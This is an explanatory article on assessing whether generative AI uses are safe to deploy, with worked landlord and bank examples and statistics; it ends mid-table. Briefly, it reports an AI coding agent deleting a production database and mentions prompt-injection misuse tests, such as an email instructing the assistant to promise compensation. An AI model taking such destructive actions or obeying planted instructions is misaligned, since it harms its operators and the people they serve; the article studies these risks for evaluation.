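# How organisations assess whether a generative AI use case is safe to deploy

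## What an organisation assesses when it approves a generative AI use

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to instructions. Those that organisations use for letters, memos and summaries mostly run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Before anyone relies on such a system at work, someone has to decide whether its errors will be acceptable in a particular use case, which is one defined task that the system does for an organisation, with its users, inputs and consequences. The assessor may be the firm that developed the system, the firm that deploys it or an outside specialist, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

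A successful assessment supports the claim that the use is governable. Definitions of "governable" differ, but roughly it means that the organisation can show, to a standard it set beforehand, that errors will be tolerable and that people will detect them in time and can correct them. The evidence standard is the amount and kind of evidence needed to show this. The right standard is much less obvious than it sounds, as is the value of running more tests on the same task or similar ones.

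Suppose a landlord with 8,000 homes wants an AI assistant to draft replies to tenants' emails. The assistant searches the landlord's policies and the tenant's repair history and writes a draft, which a housing officer corrects and sends.

### Why a good model does not settle it

The landlord will be using a configuration, which is the model working together with its settings, prompts (the standing instructions), document search, tools, safeguards and human review. The assessment could start from the developer's safety tests and public benchmark scores, but these cover only the model. In *EnterpriseVal*, a proposed evaluation method for companies, Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026) deliberately include the reviewers in their definition of a system, so one model with two different review arrangements counts as two systems.

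Documents alone can change how a model behaves. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs that a search program had picked from Wikipedia. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and the landlord's assistant uses it too. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, a small open model, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The rate was still 7.9% when the paragraphs held no harmful answer, so dangerous paragraphs explain little of the rise. In one case, a model used a text about police GPS trackers to give advice on evading pursuit.

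Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results hardly changed in the same test, though, and later work narrows the finding. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) controlled which documents five small open models received. Every model gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the dangerous information and least often when the documents were irrelevant. The effect of documents that were only on the same topic varied by model. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of the five without documents and the least safe when a document contained the answer. These experiments tested harmful requests, which are not the landlord's main worry, but they show that a model's safety record may not hold once document search is added.

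How people use a model also affects the result. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and assigned most of them a chatbot for help. Given the scenarios directly, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly relied on web search or their own knowledge. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the opening message left out some of the information the model needed. Similarly, a tenant reporting a broken boiler may not mention that there is a newborn baby in the home. The models were already old when the study was published, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing the models alone could not have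 revealed the gap between their results and those of the people using them.

### From a description to an acceptance threshold

No single standard sets the steps of an assessment. In August 2026, the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft framework (NIST, 2026). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a way for organisations to build their own tests instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones. Most published methods still follow a similar order, starting with a written description of the use and the people it could harm.

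In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argue that this description should come before the choice of metric. Their example is a rail operator that wants AI to rank job applicants. The accuracy of the ranking is only one concern, because a recruiter under time pressure may default to the names at the top. In the landlord's case, the AI might draft a reply that wrongly refuses a repair, an officer with forty emails still to clear might send it without checking it, and the tenant might stop asking. Which harms matter depends on the setting. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), who work at Singapore's government technology agency, contrast a maker of aerospace parts, for whom a wrong technical detail is dangerous and hateful content is a remote concern, with a companion chatbot, for which the priorities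 are reversed.

The organisation then sorts the use by risk, which determines how much testing it needs. Ali and colleagues score autonomy from 0 (answering questions) to 4 (acting on systems, with review afterwards) and consequence from 1 (internal and reversible) to 4 (regulatory, customer or financial harm). They average the two scores and round up. The landlord's assistant drafts for a human editor, so its autonomy score is 1. If its drafts only inform an officer's judgement, its consequence score is 2 and the result is 2. The landlord must then check that its graders agree, report uncertainty and run each task at least twice. If the assistant also drafts letters about arrears and eviction, the consequence score rises to 4 and the result to 3. The landlord must then also measure pass^k, the probability that the system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. Narrowing a use can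 therefore reduce the testing needed to approve it. The law imposes further duties on some uses, whatever their score.

The landlord then needs a reference set of test tasks with answers that experts have written or approved. Past emails are the natural source, with extra examples of the difficult kinds. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and counts a task as good only if two specialists would independently reach the same verdict on it. It also recommends including both cases where the system should act and cases where it should not, so the landlord's set needs some emails for which the right draft is "an officer will call you". Twenty tasks are plenty for a developer checking whether a recent change broke something, but far too few for an approval, as the arithmetic below shows.

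There are three ways to grade the outputs:

- **Experts** read each draft against the reference answer. They are the best standard available, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Ali and colleagues let a metric count only if the graders' agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect) reaches 0.6. Below that, they rewrite the grading instructions.
- **Fixed rules** are checks in ordinary code, for instance that a letter contains the repair number and the right deadline. They are cheap and give the same verdict every time. They are also brittle: a rule that looks for "21 days" fails a letter that promises "three weeks", and passes one that has the date right and the advice wrong.
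- **Automated graders** are language models that score another system's outputs. They cope with free text at scale, but they carry biases, among them a preference for longer or more confident answers and for their own writing.

The graders will usually measure the hallucination rate, the share of statements that the permitted sources do not support. Under the definition that Ali and colleagues use, a true statement in the draft still counts as a hallucination if it comes from any other source, because the officer has to be able to trace it.

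Trusting an automated grader because it agrees closely with a few human scores is unsafe, though many teams do it, as Arawjo (2026) shows in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. In his simulations of comparisons between systems, the risk of a false finding peaked, for many common measures of agreement, when agreement looked "almost perfect". His remedy, which Ali and colleagues also adopt, is to measure the grader's bias on a random sample and subtract it. For example, a grader might mark 5% of 1,000 drafts as defective. If it marks 6 in a random sample of 100 of those drafts and experts mark 9, it is undercounting by three percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8%. This estimate no longer depends on the grader being right, but the correction is uncertain because it rests on only 100 expert judgements.

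The last step in this stage is to set the acceptance threshold, the score that the use must reach. Ali and colleagues have the business owner, the model's owner and the risk department agree on it before they see results, because a threshold chosen afterwards tends to be just below the system's score. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding whether an AI agent may handle cases alone, similarly uses one set of cases to choose the cut-off for human review, then freezes it before testing on another 375. Goh and colleagues, who know of no general standard for "safe enough", are less strict and suggest using the first results as a baseline. The landlord can combine these approaches by learning from a first round, fixing the threshold, and then testing on emails that nobody has used for tuning.

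### What a test score can support

The landlord decides that at most 10% of drafts may contain a factual error when they reach an officer. It grades 200 drafts and finds errors in 12, or 6%. Another 200 would have given a somewhat different rate, so the landlord calculates a 95% interval using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. If it repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. Here the interval runs from 3.5% to 10.2%. The upper end is just over the threshold, so the landlord cannot yet claim to have met it. If it found errors in 24 of 400 drafts, also 6%, the interval would be 4.1% to 8.8%, and the landlord could claim to have met the threshold.

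The choice of formula for a confidence interval matters in small tests. The textbook 95% interval is the observed error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In simulations with 100 test items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. If a test finds no errors, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the true error rate is certain to be zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead.

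A system that makes no errors in n trials, a result organisations like to report, could still have a true error rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that Carter and Woolson (2004) set out for small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*.

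| Trials, all without error | True error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the landlord answers 10,000 emails a year, a flawless test on 100 of them is compatible with 300 defective drafts a year. That may be acceptable for errors that officers will fix in seconds, but not for a draft that tells someone who smells gas to wait for an appointment. The landlord would need about 3,000 error-free trials on emails reporting a smell of gas to bring the upper bound on the rate of such errors down to one in a thousand.

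The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble future emails. It fails if staff chose the test emails because they were tidy, or if the supplier replaced the model partway through. It fails badly against attackers, who look for a rare email that causes an error and then send it repeatedly. Related cases provide less evidence than independent ones, so twenty emails answered five times each provide less evidence than a hundred different emails. The calculation also assumes that graders notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends that medical reviewers who meet a report of no harm find out how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients took part and for how long. If the landlord's graders spot only seven in ten defective drafts and find none in a hundred, the true defect rate could still be as high as about 4.3%, rather than 3%.

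### Misuse, pilot and live use

Misuse needs a separate test because ordinary test emails reveal little about how the assistant handles attacks. A tenant might ask for a neighbour's phone number, or hide an instruction in an email telling the assistant to promise compensation. Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing government chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and another 33,600 that applied known attack techniques to those prompts. They sent the prompts to the complete application, as a user would, rather than to the model inside it. They warn that a perfect score covers only the attacks the testers tried, and that a poor score need not rule out deployment if, say, a login requirement keeps most attackers away.

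All of this evidence comes from before deployment, so the landlord can test the gas-leak email a thousand times without hurting anyone. But these tests cover only situations that someone thought to include, and they provide little information about the officers. In a pilot, a few officers use the assistant on real emails for a limited time. Simulating users would be quicker, but when Bean and colleagues tried it, the simulated patients did better than the real people had, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones.

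The pilot is also the time to measure the catch rate, the share of defective drafts that reviewers detect. Ali and colleagues propose planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. If 6% of drafts are defective and officers catch 70% of those, 1.8% of emails go out with defects, or 180 a year. Organisations often assume the catch rate instead of measuring it. *READY or Not* openly includes an assumed success rate for human review in its estimate, but its statistical bound doesn't cover that assumption. Ali and colleagues suspect that the catch rate is below 70% for fluent drafts with citations and falls as the drafts improve, but this has not yet been tested. The rate measured in a pilot may also be too high, because people who know they are in a trial tend to read more carefully than they will in a busy month.

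With these results the landlord can approve the use, refuse it, approve a narrower version, or collect more data if the interval lies across the threshold. After approval, live use becomes the third source of evidence. It covers the full range of tenants and emails, including ones nobody imagined. But errors can now do real harm, and there is no reference answer to compare each draft with, so the landlord mainly finds the errors it looks for. Complaints help, but a tenant who receives a confident, incorrect refusal may not realise it is wrong. Many organisations therefore rely on dip sampling, in which staff check a small sample of live outputs. The sample should be random, and the arithmetic above still applies. Fifty emails without an error in a month only rule out an error rate above about 6% for that month.

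Approval covers only the configuration that the landlord tested. Ali and colleagues treat any change to it as a reason to evaluate again. Anthropic recommends keeping the tasks that a system already passes and rerunning them after each change, when nearly all should still pass. A new model from the supplier and a new repairs policy in the document store are obvious triggers. A change in staff workload is the easiest to miss because it doesn't involve software. If the landlord doubles the number of drafts each officer has to check in a day, the rate at which officers caught errors in the pilot no longer applies.

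## Three proposals for when a use counts as governable

The landlord's case for its email assistant has three parts: test results, officers who can stop a bad draft, and records that let someone trace a mistake later. Three proposals from 2026 each centre on one of these parts, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same use.

### Enough evidence for the decision

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, ask whether an organisation has enough evidence for a decision, rather than whether the system is good. Call the decision D (say, "deploy the assistant") and the available evidence E. Conf(D | E) is then a number between 0 and 1 for how confident the organisation can be that the evidence warrants the decision. Their rule is:

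Take action D if and only if Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

The organisation must set the threshold τ beforehand, and set it higher when a wrong decision could hurt people. Srivastava and Sah compare the threshold to "beyond reasonable doubt", which is a standard of evidence rather than a probability of guilt. If confidence is below the threshold, the organisation can collect more evidence, defer the decision or add other controls. The approach borrows from financial auditing and the safety case, a structured argument that links a claim of safety to its evidence.

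Srivastava and Sah call a system "evaluable", rather than governable, when it keeps producing evidence good enough for such decisions. This takes six properties, which look like this for the landlord:

| Property | What the organisation must be able to do | The landlord's version |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | See the outcomes that matter | Keep drafts, officers' edits and complaints |
| Attributability | Separate the system's effect from other causes | Give the assistant to some officers at random and compare |
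| Intervenability | Change the system or switch it off | Return to manual replies the same day |
| Verifiability | Let an outsider check the evidence and repeat the analysis | Hand an auditor the graded emails |
| Calibration | Show that stated confidence matches how often it proves right | Look back at earlier approvals made with "95% confidence" |
| Temporal validity | Show that the evidence still applies | Retest when the repairs policy changes |

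A serious weakness in one property limits how governable a use is, however strong the other five are. For example, perfect logs don't help much if they describe a model the supplier has since replaced.

Their main example is two imaginary hospitals that use the same diagnostic model. Both report 94% accuracy on their own past patients. Hospital A introduced the model in a randomised rollout, so it can compare results with the previous standard of care. It also logs each time a clinician overrides the model, monitors for drift and keeps an audit trail. Hospital B let clinicians use the model wherever they found it helpful, has no comparison group and doesn't record overrides systematically. Hospital A can use its evidence to defend its decision to use the model. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure and doesn't know, for instance, whether its clinicians notice when the model is wrong.

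The example is persuasive about continuing to use a system, but less so about starting. Hospital A got its best evidence by using the model on patients, so that evidence could not have been a condition of the first approval. The randomised comparison also fits awkwardly with Srivastava and Sah's own distinction between two decisions. They base the decision on whether a system may operate mostly on stress tests and similar checks, and the decision on whether it deserves more money on causal comparisons. A rollout like Hospital A's mainly informs the decision about money, although it could also reveal harm.

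The bigger difficulty is that Conf has no fixed method of measurement. Srivastava and Sah allow several, including Bayesian probability and structured expert judgement, and leave the choice to the organisation. Using Bayesian probability, the landlord could calculate how likely it is that the true error rate is below its 10% limit. If it starts by treating every error rate as equally likely, 12 errors in 200 drafts give a probability of about 97%, and 24 errors in 400 give about 99.7%. Either test is enough if τ is 95%, but only the larger one is enough if τ is 99%. The 95% Wilson interval for the smaller test went just over the limit, so two reasonable methods can give different results for the same 200 drafts.

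Even 99.7% covers only one claim. It leaves out the officers' catch rate, misuse and the rare email about a gas leak. Srivastava and Sah don't say how to combine such different kinds of evidence, and they call this the most important open theoretical question in their programme.

Calibration is also hard to check for approvals. Srivastava and Sah contrast two organisations that both claim 95% confidence, but one is right 95% of the time and the other 65%. The second still has about a one in four chance of getting at least eight of its first ten approvals right, and ten approvals might take years. It is also unclear what "right" means here, since an approval can turn out well or badly whether or not it was well supported.

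Temporal validity has a similar problem. As an illustration, Srivastava and Sah let confidence decay exponentially, following Conf₀ · e^(−λt), where Conf₀ is the starting confidence and λ is the rate of decay. If Conf₀ is 0.95, the threshold is 0.90 and λ is 0.1 a year, the approval expires after about six and a half months. But nobody knows λ for an email assistant, and a new model from the supplier can suddenly make the evidence obsolete.

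Srivastava and Sah report no trial of the framework and say nobody has checked it against the results of real decisions. Two organisations could follow it faithfully and still reach opposite decisions from the same evidence. For now, it is most useful as a list of evidence to collect and a reason to set the threshold early.

### Errors that show before the answer is fixed

*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026) defines "governability" much more narrowly, as the degree to which a model's errors on a given task are detectable before commitment and correctable once detected. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and commitment is the point at which the direction of the rest of the answer is settled. Governability is separate from accuracy because a model that is rarely wrong may still give no warning when it is.

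Combining the two conditions gives a matrix with four cells, each of which permits a different kind of deployment:

| | Correction works | Correction does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning before commitment** | *Governable*: software can detect and correct errors as the system runs | *Monitor only*: a person must approve actions, or software must block them |
| **No warning** | *Steer blind*: nothing shows when to correct, so consequential actions need outside verification | *Ungovernable*: choose another model, verify externally or do not let it act alone |

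Ruddell tested six small open models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and listed twelve kinds of reasoning task. Three of the models had no training in following instructions and could not keep to the test format, so Ruddell could check only the other three for warnings.

In the main test, the model has to take 8, double it, subtract 4 and multiply by the number of steps so far. Ruddell counts "start with 8" as a step, which makes the answer 36. A second version of the prompt says that reading the problem is also a step, which leads the model to answer 48. While the model writes, a detector tracks its hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes internally for each token. It looks for a jump in "trajectory tension", which compares how sharply the hidden state's movement is changing with how fast the state is moving.

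Only Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, gave a warning. The tension jumped at token 37 and the model committed to 48 at token 94, which left 57 tokens to intervene, or one to two seconds on a consumer graphics card. Mistral-7B-Instruct committed at token 10 with no jump, and Llama-3.2-3B gave no warning either. Mistral accepted corrections despite giving no warning, which makes it "steer blind". Ruddell had not finished testing corrections on Llama.

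The warning also depended on the model's decoding setting. Ruddell reports a detection rate of 100% under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Greedy decoding normally produces the same text every time, so this figure tells us little more than a single successful run would. When the model sampled among likely tokens, the detector found a warning in 17 of 50 runs, or 34%. The model committed to an answer in 48 of the 50 runs, including 31 without a warning. Changing one setting can therefore move a use from one cell of the matrix to another.

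The experiment supports much less than the matrix promises:

- The "wrong" answer may not be an error. If reading the problem counts as a step, four steps have taken place and 48 is correct. The jump in Phi-3-mini might be a reaction to an odd instruction.
- The results for the twelve kinds of task are about accuracy. Asked who is taller if John is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than John, all three models tested answered "John". Ruddell's published warning results come from two arithmetic problems, so the matrix contains whole models, although the definition applies to a model and a task together.
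- Ruddell didn't report how often the detector raises false alarms. A monitor that interrupts every second draft would soon be switched off.
- The models were small and already old, and the paper withheld the detector's formula. Ruddell also founded a company that sells assessments based on the method, and discloses this.

An April follow-up, *Structural Rigidity and the 57-Token Predictive Window* (Ruddell, 2026), gives the formula for tension and extends the tests to seven models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Phi-3-mini was again the only governable model, and Ruddell describes the 57-token window as specific to that task, model and configuration. None of the 72 tests of factual hallucination produced a warning. Ruddell suggests this is because a model with no stored knowledge of a fact has nothing to pull it away from a false answer, so no instrument of this kind could detect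 a conflict.

Other detectors do pick up signs of hallucination. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of three models, including close relatives of the Mistral and Llama models in which Ruddell had found no signal. Given one faithful and one hallucinated answer in English, the best classifiers picked out the hallucination 77% to 84% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Some of them used only the hidden state from just before the model began to answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes a detector that flags invented names and other entities as the model writes them. With Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in Ruddell's follow-up, it scored 0.90 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tasks differ from Ruddell's, but I would not read a flat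 tension curve as proof that a model gives no warning.

Most organisations rent a model over the internet and see only its output, so they cannot use its hidden states. This may make little difference to how well they can detect errors. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a detector from everything available on the output side and then added hidden states. On the same scale, the addition improved detection by about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice ones.

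The way an organisation arranges the work can also provide a warning. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) defines governability as how reliably a system detects when it is not right. It tests this on 11 appeals against refusals of insurance cover for treatment. Seck's design splits each appeal into separate steps, such as checking rules and challenging the result, and then decides whether a person must review the case. The design sent all its errors to human review, while two simpler designs each made five or six silent errors, meaning wrong decisions that were not flagged. Seck's design had no silent errors in 11 cases, but its true rate could still be as high as 24%. A system that sent every appeal to a person would also have no silent errors, so the measure needs a second figure for how much work reaches the reviewers.

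Ruddell's definition makes most sense for systems that act as soon as they produce an output, for example by running a command or making a payment. The landlord's drafts go to an officer before they are emailed, so an error can still be detected in time after the model has finished.

### Records that can answer questions afterwards

In July 2025 an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a production database. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, examined public accounts of this and two similar incidents involving the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. In all three cases, the accounts showed who acted and what the agent did, but not which policy authorised the action or what limits applied to the agent's permissions. The companies may hold better records privately, and the Cursor account is an anonymous forum post.

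Solozobov calls the underlying mistake the container fallacy, which is assuming that because a log exists, someone can use it to answer the question they will have. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests for this mistake with 64 invented cases. They cover eight types of record, such as reasoning logs, signed delegations of authority and logs of blocked tool calls. Each type appears in one complete version and seven damaged ones, including one that lacks the policy and one that keeps only the final action.

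The test covers eight properties of a decision:

- who acted
- on whose authority
- what action the agent was allowed to take and did take
- which policy applied
- what the decision relied on
- which data or tools the agent touched
- which versions of the model and prompt were in use
- how strongly the record can be verified

Fixed rules, written alongside the cases, determine the correct verdicts. Only the eight complete cases count as sufficient. A check "overclaims" when it accepts a record that lacks something needed to answer the question.

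The simplest checks wrongly accepted many cases. Accepting any case with a trace (a record of the agent's steps) was wrong in 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%. Accepting any record in a valid format was also wrong in 75% of cases, and accepting any entry in a signed or chained ledger was wrong in 50%. All three checks failed whenever the policy or the delegation of authority was missing, and whenever the records disagreed about who had acted.

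These percentages are less informative than they look. Each check failed on either all eight cases with a given kind of damage or none of them, so 75% means the check missed six of the eight conditions in the test. Choosing different kinds of damage would have produced a different figure. Solozobov says the test doesn't estimate how often real records fall short.

Solozobov also tested a more elaborate scorer that judges each property separately, along with two stricter simple checks. One check required four kinds of document, and the other applied a validator made for each type of record. All three methods accepted the eight complete cases and rejected the rest, so none overclaimed. The scorer should also be able to locate the gap, but it judged only 56.25% of the individual properties correctly, and only 25% for the property covering what action the agent was allowed to take. The useful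 part of DEMM-Bench is therefore its list of questions. The landlord could pick a few sent emails at random and see whether its staff can answer those questions about them.

### One assistant, different verdicts

Suppose the landlord's assistant made 24 errors in 400 test drafts. A pilot measured how many of these errors officers catch, an outside auditor repeated the grading, and the landlord can switch the assistant off within an hour. The landlord set its threshold beforehand, and the evidence meets it. Under Srivastava and Sah's rule, the landlord can approve the use.

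Suppose also that the model accepts corrections but gives no warning before it commits to a wrong answer. In Ruddell's matrix such a model is "steer blind", so it doesn't meet that definition of governable. The use can still go ahead because the matrix requires outside verification, which the officer provides. If the landlord later lets routine replies go out unread, the earlier approval lapses because those replies are no longer verified.

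The landlord keeps each sent email with the officer's name and the time, but it overwrites the repairs policy whenever the policy changes and doesn't log which passages the document search gave the model. In March the assistant drafts a refusal to repair a tenant's window, and an officer sends it. The policy changes in April, and the tenant complains in June. The landlord can show who sent the refusal and what it said, but not which policy text it was based on. Its records are therefore insufficient by the standard of DEMM-Bench, although the test results haven't changed.

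Conversely, an assistant with complete records might get 30% of its drafts wrong. The landlord could explain every error afterwards, but the error rate would be three times the limit.

Poor records also make errors harder to correct. If the June complaint reveals that the search had been supplying an outdated policy, the landlord needs to find every other tenant who was refused because of it. Staff can do this quickly if they have a dated copy of each policy and a log of the passages used. Otherwise, they would have to reread months of emails and guess which refusals relied on the outdated policy.

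## A global bank tests AI-drafted credit memos

The landlord example is imaginary, but Ali and colleagues also tried parts of their method, EnterpriseVal, at an unnamed global bank. The main trial covered credit memos, in which bank analysts assess whether a company can repay a loan. An analyst uploads the company's filings, brokers' research and the bank's own financial data. The system drafts one of the memo's 13 sections, with citations, and the analyst edits it. A separate step checks the draft against the bank's credit policy.

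A fluent draft can break that policy without looking wrong. For instance, the instructions for the repayment section forbid the system to list a revolving credit facility as a source of repayment. Such a facility works much like a company credit card, so using it for repayment would only replace one debt with another.

The bank also tried using AI to rewrite internal procedures and to judge whether its internal controls met its standards. Experts were still grading the control assessments when Ali and colleagues wrote, so only the memos and procedures have results.

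### How much testing a memo needs

Before testing, the bank has to freeze the configuration, which Ali and colleagues write as a list of six parts:

σ = ⟨M, P, Φ, U, Γ, H⟩

M is the model with its settings, P the prompts and policies, Φ the document search and memory, U the tools and permissions, Γ the safeguards and logs, and H the human reviewers with their checkpoints. A change to any part, including H, requires a new evaluation. When the bank compares two models, it must keep everything except M the same, because otherwise a better prompt could explain the better score.

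As in the landlord's case, the level of testing, E, is the average of the autonomy score a (0 to 4) and the consequence score c (1 to 4), rounded up:

E = ⌈(a + c) / 2⌉

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Experts grade at least 100 units, such as sentences |
| 2 | Graders must agree, scores need confidence intervals, and each task runs at least twice |
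| 3 | At least four attempts per task to measure pass^k, logs of the system's steps, and a limit on the cost of each successful task |
| 4 | Simulated attacks, independent validation and monitoring in live use |

Credit memos scored 1 for autonomy and 3 for consequence, which put them at level 2. Procedures (1 and 2) were also at level 2, and control assessments (2 and 3) were at level 3.

The memos' level depends heavily on how the bank classes the harm. A consequence score of 3 is for outputs that alter records or decisions, while 4 is for regulatory, customer or financial harm. A bad loan is a financial harm, so the bank could reasonably have given the memos a 4, which would have moved them to level 3.

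Averaging also lets low autonomy offset high stakes. Only three of the 20 possible combinations reach level 4, and all of them have an autonomy score of at least 3. Under this formula, a tool that only drafts never needs independent validation, however large the loans are.

### Two thresholds and three verdicts

Each metric that counts towards the decision has two acceptance thresholds. The outer threshold is the worst score the bank could tolerate with its current review arrangements. The inner threshold is the score at which its risk department would accept lighter controls. For hallucinations in credit memos, the outer threshold was 10% of sentences and the inner threshold was 5%.

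The bank compares both thresholds with the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval, which leads to one of three verdicts:

- **Reject** if any metric fails its outer threshold.
- **Scale** if every metric meets its inner threshold.
- **Conditional** in all other cases. The bank can use the system with extra review or a narrower scope, and sets a date for reaching the inner thresholds.

A high score on one metric cannot make up for a low score on another because the metrics measure different harms. If the policy check misses half of the breaches, perfect citations won't make the memo comply with the policy. An average of the two scores would hide the failure. Ali and colleagues therefore use averages only to rank systems that have already passed.

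The strict rule sometimes rejects good systems by chance. A system with a 95% chance of passing each of six independent metrics has only a 74% chance of passing all six. To limit this, Ali and colleagues apply thresholds only to metrics whose failure would cause material harm. They expect banks to reverse fewer approvals under the strict rule, but haven't tested this.

The gap between the two thresholds also determines how many units the experts must grade:

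n ≥ z² · p(1 − p) / δ²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected score and δ is the gap. For the credit memos, the expected score is about 85% and the gap is five percentage points, so the formula gives 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 196 units for each metric.

Grading 196 sentences from a handful of memos would not be enough, because sentences in the same memo tend to share faults. For example, one missing filing can cause errors throughout a section. If experts grade 20 sentences from each memo and the correlation between sentences in the same memo is 0.1, then 196 sentences provide about as much information as 68 independent ones. Ali and colleagues recommend intervals that account for this clustering.

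### Correcting an automated grader with a few expert grades

The correction for an automated grader's bias that Ali and colleagues adopt is called prediction-powered inference. As a formula:

corrected score = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − h)

The first term is the average of the automated grades f over all N outputs. The second is the average difference between the automated grade f and the expert grade h over the n outputs that have both.

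Suppose the automated grader accepts 84% of 2,000 citations. In a random sample of 200, it accepts 85% and experts accept 80%, so the corrected score is 79%.

This works because the experts grade a random sample, so the grader's average error in that sample is a fair estimate of its average error on all the citations. If the experts graded only the citations that looked suspicious, the correction would be biased.

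The automated grades also make the estimate more precise, provided they mostly match the experts' grades. If the two sets of grades disagree on 14 of the 200 citations, the margin of error is about 3.9 points. Without the automated grades, the margin would be 5.5 points, and experts would have to grade nearly 400 citations to reduce it to 3.9.

This advantage can disappear when errors are rare. Suppose experts find 4 unsupported sentences in a sample of 200, while the automated grader flags 7, including 3 of the same ones. The experts and the grader disagree on 5 sentences, more than the number of real errors, and the corrected estimate is less precise than one based on the experts' grades alone. Although they agree on 97.5% of sentences, their agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) is only 0.53, below the required 0.6.

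The bank has not yet used prediction-powered inference. People graded the memos in the pilot, and calibrating an automated grader is on the list of further work.

### What the graders found

The bank tested two models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 4.

| Metric | Outer threshold | Inner threshold | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | under 10% | under 5% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
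| Citation precision | over 65% | over 70% | 88% | 76% |
| Key-element capture | over 50% | over 55% | 99% | 96% |
| Irrelevance rate | under 50% | under 55% | 23% | 28% |
| Guidance precision | over 75% | over 80% | 98% | 93% |
| Guidance recall | over 75% | over 80% | 80% | 95% |

Citation precision is the share of cited passages that the citing paragraph actually uses. The graders were lenient and accepted a citation if the paragraph reflected any part of the passage. Key-element capture is the share of an expert's expected points that appear in the draft. The last two rows cover the policy check. Guidance precision is the share of its warnings that were right, and guidance recall is the share of real breaches it flagged. With Gemini, the check missed one breach in five.

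On these figures alone, Llama's verdict is "scale" and Gemini's is "conditional", because Gemini scored 80% and "scale" requires more than 80%. But the bank didn't record how many items the graders scored, so nobody can calculate the intervals that the verdicts are supposed to be based on.

If graders checked 100 policy items and Gemini's recall was 80%, the 95% Wilson interval would run from about 71% to 87%. That range includes both thresholds, so the true recall could be good enough to scale or bad enough to reject. In this case, Ali and colleagues' written algorithm returns "reject" with a warning that the sample is too small, but their explanation of the rule calls for more samples and no verdict. Even 196 items would give an interval of 74% to 85%, and the lower end would not clear the outer threshold until about 290 items.

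Llama got a better verdict, but it too might be only "conditional". If graders checked 100 citations, the interval for its 76% citation precision would be 67% to 83%, and the lower end is below the inner threshold of 70%. If 16 of 500 sentences were unsupported (3.2%), the interval would be 2.0% to 5.1%, so its hallucination rate could also miss its threshold.

The bank also didn't record how closely the graders agreed or whether both models had the same prompts and document search, so the differences in the table may not be due to the models. Graders sometimes knew which text was AI-written. Level 2 of EnterpriseVal requires agreement figures, intervals and repeated runs, so the pilot didn't meet its own evidence standard. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and present the verdicts as an illustration of the rule.

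Some of the thresholds were also very loose. A system could omit 44% of the points an expert expects and still qualify to scale on that metric. Both models did far better, but passing is weak evidence that a memo is good enough.

Writing down the thresholds was still useful because it exposed a mistake in the pair for irrelevance, where the inner threshold is easier to meet than the outer one. Doing the same for the control assessments showed that the original design had the model score its own hallucinations.

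### Changing the weights changes the ranking

To rank the two models, Ali and colleagues put every metric on a common scale, where 0 is the outer threshold and 1 is the inner one. Citation precision of 76%, for example, becomes (76 − 65) / (70 − 65), or 2.2. They cap scores at 3 so that one excellent result can't dominate.

| Metric | Gemini 2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 1.68 | 1.36 |
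| Citation precision | 3 (capped) | 2.2 |
| Guidance recall | 1 | 3 (capped) |
| Each of the other three | 3 (capped) | 3 (capped) |

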